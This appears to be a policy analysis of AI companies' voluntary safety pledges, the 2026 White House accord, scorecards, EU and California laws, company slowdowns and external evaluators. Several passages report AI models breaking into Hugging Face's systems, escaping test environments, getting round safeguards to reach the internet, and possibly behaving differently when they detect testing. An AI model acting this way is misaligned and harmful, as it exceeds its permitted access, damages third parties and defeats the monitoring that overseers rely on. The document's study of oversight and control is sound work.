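Since 2023, AI companies have made many safety pledges to governments. Each company makes its pledge separately, which raises fewer antitrust problems than a promise to its rivals. Almost every large developer has signed at least one, but none of the main pledges includes them all, and the missing companies differ from pledge to pledge.

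| Instrument | What it asks | Who signed or joined | Large developers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (from July 2023) | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks, label AI-made sound and pictures | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers |
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Contribute to joint safety research and shared practice | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from May 2024 | xAI, Apple and Nvidia (at the end of 2024) |
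| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish a safety framework with limits on acceptable risk | 20 companies, including the six Forum members, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and Zhipu | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | Test models, secure data, be open about models, research frontier risks | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu | Western developers |
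| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Document models, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI for one chapter of three | Meta and, at the launch, the big Chinese developers |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Set up four layers of internal and external control | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon |
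| Paris Call (November 2026) | Build shutdown mechanisms, accept outside testing | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Make AI safe and honest by design, keep humans in control | Drawn up with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Meta and xAI are not among the companies named |

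Outside the Chinese row, only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row. Google is missing only from the Paris Call, and Microsoft only from the September accord. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had barely started when the first companies signed in 2023, so its absence from the first row hardly counts as a refusal. It accepted the safety chapter of the European code but refused two others, objecting in particular to the copyright rules. Meta rejected the whole code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the law it was meant to explain.

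The Seoul commitments are the most demanding on paper. Each signatory promises to state what level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level. The White House commitments covered less than they seemed to, as Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best, so a new model that didn't surpass it was exempt. Apple, the last signatory, joined in 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

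It isn't clear that anyone has signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists five signatories, but Faisal (*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The participants wrote it in confidential discussions, according to ABC News (*King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that published it, does not intend it as a system of regulation. One of the ten principles is that prudence at the frontier is common sense (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026), which is so general that a company would find it difficult to break.

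The Chinese commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close ties to the government. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that they closely resembled the Seoul commitments, although they set no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed both. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments but not the Western pledges.

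### Who may join the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's four founders said in 2023 that they would admit companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint projects. They defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models. These criteria exclude careful companies that have no frontier model, as well as frontier developers that show no interest in safety.

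These conditions resemble those of GIFCT, the terrorist content forum, and have the same drawback, because the developer that most worries the others may be the one that doesn't qualify. They also set few requirements for members after joining. Meta was a member when it refused the European code. Members get benefits including technical reports on how to write a safety framework and an agreement to share information about threats.

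### The September accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Three of the six companies, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems or beyond their test environments (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control.

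1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the model itself.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
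4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model under test reaches the open internet, the first layer should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should find that the alarm is broken. If the team misses this, the auditor should discover it and tell the board committee.

This audit is more thorough than the early reviews of American chemical makers. But the auditor judges controls that the company chose, and reports to the company's board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or stop at a given level of risk.

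The accord had no penalties or timetable when the companies signed it. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves room for laws later.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and met the six companies on 3 December. Each agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.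 The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), and LaCasse writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who distrusts the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, is one of the task force's vice chairs.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the pledge came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before. He then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the companies agreed to it. Five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico a similar account, and two of them said that Huang and administration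 officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but neither company signed, as Stan reports in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Both companies had already signed the stricter European code, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later, so not signing the accord doesn't show that they objected to safety rules in general.

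### Joining or diluting?

Meta refused the European code, drafted a looser American agreement 14 months later, and then stayed out of the Paris Call. It may have wanted to prevent a law. After months of hacking incidents, an agreement signed at the White House gave politicians a reason to put off legislation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Johnson told reporters an earlier House report's ideas for legislation were now obsolete. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted this as a claim that the job was done. Arvind Narayanan thought the Do Not Track talks had helped advertisers in much the same way.

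The more generous explanation is that Meta objected to the code's legal effects in Europe, not to outside checks as such. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord asks for an auditor who reports to independent directors. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and so did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants far stricter rules. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step. Some experimental evidence also supports starting with what a reluctant firm will accept, since the coalitions in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment did better when members set their own minimum.

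The accord cancelled no existing promise or duty, so it could only have weakened a future American law. It has not visibly done so yet. Congress is considering several serious bills, and Democrats, who are more inclined to regulate, take control in January. Meta's response to a bill that makes the four layers compulsory would be better evidence of its motives than anything it has said so far. If Meta sincerely wants audits, it should welcome a law that requires them of its rivals too, but if it wanted to avoid a law, it would cite the accord as a reason not to pass one.

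Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society told NPR that the only ways to reduce the risks were legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. If Pascal is right, it hardly matters which explanation of Meta's conduct is correct.

### Scoring companies on the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They gave a company a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

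| Company | Score (percent) | Forum member at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3 | yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0 | yes |
| Google | 76.7 | yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3 | yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7 | yes |
| IBM | 53.3 | no |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0 | no |
| Cohere | 43.3 | no |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7 | no |
| Apple | 13.3 | no |

(The paper gives 36.7 for Adobe, but its averages for the groups that include Adobe work only if the figure is 50.)

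The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for insider threats.

A company that scored zero may still protect its model weights. Describing security measures in detail can help a thief, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of compliance. Some develop few models of their own, so they have less to protect. The scoring can also overstate a company's efforts. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

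Forum members averaged 74.4 percent and the other companies 40.7 percent. This doesn't show that joining the Forum made companies behave better, because the Forum admits only companies that already take safety seriously. The same selection bias complicated the studies of chemical makers. The commitments also better suited companies that build the most capable models, and only those companies can join.

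The scoring itself accounts for up to 3 of the 34 percentage points in the gap. Companies earned one of the 30 available points by belonging to a body whose members share information about risks, and most of the seven that earned it did so through the Forum.

The scores also cannot separate the effect of belonging to the Forum from the effect of signing early. The first seven companies to sign the commitments averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. But the first seven were the six companies that belonged to the Forum by 2024, plus Inflection, which scored 36.7 percent and is a poor comparison because Microsoft hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

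Amazon and Meta would have made a better test because they joined the Forum only in May 2024. Comparing their scores before and after joining could have shown whether anything changed, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. They also scored only signatories, so their results can't show whether a developer that had signed nothing would have done as well as Apple, or better.

### Later scorecards

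The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison between signatories and other companies, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety framework. By December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with such a framework, all of which had signed at Seoul or soon afterwards. Eight other signatories were not on the list, although the deadline had passed in February. xAI also missed the deadline, publishing only a draft in time and the final version in August.

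The commitments probably caused some of these companies to publish a framework when they did, since several frameworks appeared just before the deadline. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul meeting, so signing didn't cause those. The 12 frameworks also scored poorly when the French group SaferAI rated them against methods from older risky industries, with none getting more than 35 percent.

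The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on their overall safety practices. These are the grades it published in December 2025.

| Company | Grade | Forum member | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | yes | yes |
| xAI | D | no | yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | no | yes |
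| Meta | D | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek | D | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | no | no |

Three companies got clearly better grades than the rest, and all three belong to the Forum. Meta is also a member, but it got the same grade as DeepSeek, which signed neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones. An outsider who knew what Meta had signed would have expected a much better grade. The grades depend partly on expert opinion and largely on what companies disclose, so a company that publishes little will do badly whatever it does in private.

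No scorecard has properly tested whether signing a safety pledge changes a company's behavior. A proper test would observe conduct directly and follow the same companies before and after they signed. Researchers could observe the conduct of chemical plants through the US inventory of toxic emissions. With about ten AI companies at the frontier, even a proper test might not give a clear answer.

### Laws that bind the holdouts

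The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

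Meta refused to sign the code of practice, so it does not have to follow the code's detailed methods, but its legal duties still apply and it must show its compliance some other way. The European Commission has warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can test a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so it could face a fine of up to about $6 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

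A developer can escape the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that could interpret pictures, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company that does this loses customers, but if the model is dangerous, people elsewhere could still use it to attack Europeans.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

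California has in effect made the first part of the Seoul promise compulsory for both signatories and holdouts. But each company still writes its own framework, and a vague or modest one is easier to obey. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation, less than Tractor Supply paid for breaking California's privacy law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, invoked the Act against OpenAI, accusing it of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Disputes like this are probably unavoidable when a law holds companies to rules they wrote themselves.

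Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The main claim rests on California's computer crime law. The plaintiffs also cite the frontier AI Act to argue that OpenAI can't use the models' autonomy as a defense.

Both laws use computing power to help determine which developers they cover, but a skilled developer can build a strong model without reaching their thresholds. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model in late 2024, which is below both. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, but the assessment mainly covers what a model says about politics and other sensitive subjects.

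## Do AI companies keep their commitments when rivals are not bound?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily slowed some of their work without waiting for others to do the same. But the slowdowns were short, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. Anthropic also wants the law to impose a much longer delay on all developers than the one it has adopted alone.

### Flat and conditional promises

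A developer can make an unconditional promise, for example never to release a model that lacks a certain safeguard, or a conditional one that it may relax if a rival releases a similar model without the safeguard. The argument for conditional promises is that unconditional ones let the least careful developer take customers, money and staff from the others. However, if promises are conditional, one holdout can lead all the other developers to relax their rules.

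An invented example illustrates where the two sides differ. Suppose four developers each have a quarter of all users, and their safeguards are worth 10, 8, 6 and 2 points, so the average user gets 6.5 points of protection. If the three more careful developers keep flat promises and lose half their users to the fourth, the average falls to 4.25. If their promises are conditional and all three weaken their safeguards to the fourth's level, it falls to 2. Flat promises would lower the average to 2 only if the three lost all their users.

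Matching a careless rival therefore doesn't protect users in this example. A conditional promise helps only if the threat changes what the rival does. If the fourth developer knows the others will match it, it can't win customers by cutting safeguards, and it may raise its own. If it raised them to 6, the average would be 7.5. But as in repeated games, the rival may not believe the threat. It may also not care, and carrying out the threat hurts the public more than the rival.

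A careful company that keeps its customers can also pay for more safety research and has more say when governments write laws. The example leaves this out, and it may be the better argument for conditional promises. But a company that simply wanted to release its model would make the same argument, so it matters who decides that a rival's safeguards are weaker and whether the company has to publish its reasons.

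### OpenAI slows down in August

OpenAI had to act on one of its promises before any rival had agreed to do the same. In July its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Soon afterwards OpenAI found signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule this out and was pausing some work and slowing the model down.

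OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both events as reasons for stronger monitoring and security. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

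The new monitoring also increases computing use by about 20 percent, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, the company would get about 17 percent less done with the same chips than a rival that didn't monitor. Unlike a two-week pause, the extra computing continues as long as the monitoring does.

OpenAI kept to its own threshold while Anthropic, a close competitor, saw no need to pause at the time and carried on. This is some evidence that a company will honour a commitment that doesn't bind its rivals. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident and Anthropic had not had one as serious. The slowdown also probably delayed GPT-6 Astra itself by five weeks at most, since OpenAI had released it by 11 September.

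### Nine hours in September

Employees had been asking for something more general. In July, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). On 9 September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories.

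Dario Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Washington time the next day, 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz describes their companies as the four biggest AI laboratories, a group that does not include Meta.

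Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

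The essay's three steps depend on rivals to different degrees. Anthropic promised to take the first, giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever anyone else did. The second, limiting the rate of progress, requires other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third requires authoritarian governments to take part as well. Every step that would slow development was therefore conditional on others. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

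David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This was a reasonable test, but he ignored the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together.

The White House was not keen on the idea. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists competition, the pursuit of profit and pushback from President Trump as obstacles, and says the administration doesn't want to lose its edge over China. Seventeen days after the essay, Trump signed an accord with six companies that asks for outside auditors but sets no limit on speed, so Amodei's first step had made some headway with the government but his second had not.

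The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) also raised doubt about how investors who expected growing profits would react to a slowdown. Altman's answer for his own company was to stay private for the rest of the year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic kept preparing to go public.

### What the companies changed

Musk and Hassabis approved of the essay, but their posts did not commit their companies to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have done more. The table lists only changes to their own work, not proposals for others.

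| When (2026) | Company | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks and keeps its largest run on hold | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking skills |
| September | OpenAI | Delays training its most powerful models | An internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet |
| By November | Anthropic | Pauses general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse need to improve |
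| November | Anthropic | Puts off pretraining its next models until January at the earliest | More time for security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | Will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Concern about AI improving itself too fast |

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports OpenAI's delay in September and notes that both companies have acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, when the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, so it is the clearest case here of a company slowing down before something went wrong. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause in releases.

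The evidence for all five changes comes from the companies' own announcements. Outsiders can see that a product hasn't appeared, but they can't easily tell whether a company postponed a training run for safety or because it wasn't ready. A shortage of computing power could explain at least some of OpenAI's caution, since a company that is short of chips gives up less by postponing a large training run. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power.

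Anthropic also says it had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior people (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving senior researchers is a fairly convincing step because it puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, since rivals can hire or promote people to do the work it has stopped doing.

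Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The company is doing on its own between a sixth and a quarter of what it would accept if every developer had to do the same. This gap is about as direct a measure as anyone has of how much unbound rivals reduce a company's restraint. But Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer.

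How much progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which the company can keep using. If the new model would speed up the work by a fifth, the company loses a little under three days of progress at the old pace in a 14-day wait, and 18 days in a 90-day wait. If the new model would double the speed, it loses 14 days and 90 days. The rule therefore restrains a company very little while self-improvement is slow, and much more as it becomes fast. That is a sensible design for a speed limit, but it also means that companies will be most tempted to drop a voluntary limit when self-improvement is fast, which is when the limit matters most.

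Anthropic announced the wait weeks after saying it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Other companies may be close to that point. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

OpenAI's newest ideas mostly depend on agreement with others. On 23 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with "perplexity" as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so a better model has a lower figure. A model that gives the right word a typical probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Outsiders could run the same text through every company's model and compare the results, which would make a limit easier to check than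 a promise to be careful. But a limit on perplexity alone would not restrict reinforcement learning, which OpenAI stopped in August and which can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while developers continue building smarter systems. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI has given up nothing by proposing the limits if the laboratories never agree to them.

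### Leading by example

Amodei's answer to the problem of unbound rivals is a "race to the top". He argues that if one company shows a careful practice is possible, others will copy it because staff, customers and journalists come to expect it. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

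A careful company gets better recruits, and its rivals can get them only by being careful too, which resembles Olson's selective incentives. The quickest example of a rival following is the promise of access for outside evaluators. Within days of Anthropic's promise, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators don't stop a company from training its next model. It is less clear that a practice would spread this way if it slowed a company down, since many talented researchers want to work on the most capable systems.

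The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the strategy has a more basic fault. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example makes its rivals race too, on both capability and safety. This may be worthwhile if the example is good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practice is far from adequate, so both races make things worse. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks it works less well.

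Besides setting an example, Anthropic has supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for further rules, including compulsory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks. The November essay goes further and would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Amodei also wants states to be free to make stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the law.

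A company that asks for such laws while slowing down alone may be sincerely concerned, but it may also expect a law anyway and want to help write it. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Legislators were demanding action before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Advertisers joined the Do Not Track talks under a similar threat and lost interest as that threat faded. The threat to AI companies has grown since September, so their behaviour so far can't show what they would do without it.

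One of Amodei's promises does not depend on what rivals do. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a larger promise than a six-week delay, but it would take effect only if he and his colleagues changed their minds. Nobody outside the company can observe their beliefs, and they would have a great deal of money at stake when deciding whether AI can still be built safely.

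### How long can a leader afford to slow down?

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. In the September essay he accepted that democratic countries can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over China allows. If they slow by more than this, Chinese developers who haven't slowed will overtake them, which is the leakage argument applied to countries.

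The lead that matters depends on who is slowing down. A company that slows down alone has to worry first about its American rivals, and Amodei says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is why he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". It would use up half of a three-month lead. But he would like researchers to have an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. If all the American companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, and their lead over China would limit how long they could delay.

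Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep up their present speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead in nine months. If they continue at two-thirds of their present pace, they lose a third of a month's lead every month and stay ahead for 27 months. With a four-month lead, the same slowdown would keep them ahead for a year. Amodei makes the same point when he writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. His argument is much stronger for a modest slowdown than for a pause, and it gets weaker as the lead gets shorter.

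The calculation assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leaders' speed. It may, because a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. If half of the followers' progress came from distilling the leaders' models, a slowdown by the leaders would slow the followers too. In the example with a nine-month lead, the leaders could then continue at two-thirds pace for 54 months instead of 27 before the followers caught up.

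Distillation also makes it important which part of its work a company slows. Rivals can copy only models they can use, so when Anthropic holds back the general release of a new model, it withholds the answers they would train on. When it postpones training but keeps selling its existing models, rivals can go on learning from those. Copying can also make leakage more harmful, because a developer that learns a strong model's skills doesn't have to copy its safeguards. If that developer then publishes its model's weights, as open-weight developers do, anyone can run the copy and nobody can withdraw it.

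According to Berkowitz, Chinese developers did not share these second thoughts in September. Of his proposals for dealing with China, Amodei thinks the easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that limited missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can detect a training run. The United States and China have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

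Amodei also wants the United States to keep limiting sales of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to hold China back, and that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could escape its trade restrictions by joining. But export controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to slow down, though they may lengthen the American lead.

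## Can a shared AI evaluation body work if a large developer stays out?

People outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily check why either company slowed down, or by how much. A shared evaluation body, which tests or audits several developers' models, could check for them. A holdout does less damage to such a body than to a joint promise of restraint, because the body's findings about the other developers stay true whatever the holdout does, and it can still test anything the holdout releases. But it can't inspect a company that refuses it access, and a company may use its riskiest models internally for months before the public hears of them.

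### Who tests models before release

Two of the bodies belong to governments. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements.

| Body | What it is | How it reaches models |
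|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Voluntary early access; public models |
| CAISI | US government centre | Voluntary early access; public models |
| METR | Non-profit evaluator | A separate agreement with each developer; public models |
| Apollo Research | Independent evaluator that specialises in deception by AI | A separate agreement with each developer |
| MLCommons | Industry consortium that publishes benchmarks | Any system that will answer its questions |

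MLCommons depends least on developers' goodwill. Its AILuminate test uses about 12,000 questions covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass, and it grades the results from "Poor" to "Excellent". It can test any public chatbot this way, but the test doesn't measure how the company behaves.

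OpenAI gives early access to the widest range of testers, a practice it dates to GPT-4, released in 2023. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named the two government institutes, METR, Apollo and the firm Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. They received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidate. Anthropic has also given both governments access to unreleased models, and Google gave the British institute early access to Gemini 3. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic worked with METR on its risk report of May 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. xAI did not. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, appear to give these Western bodies no access before release.

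Evaluators with early access to a model can still learn little about its safety. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and warned that their results were preliminary, covered only some capabilities and did not indicate whether the model was safe to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### Employee-like access

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may detect it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo adds that final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which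 began much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like that of its own staff, are meant to fix this. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would admit them to verify its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

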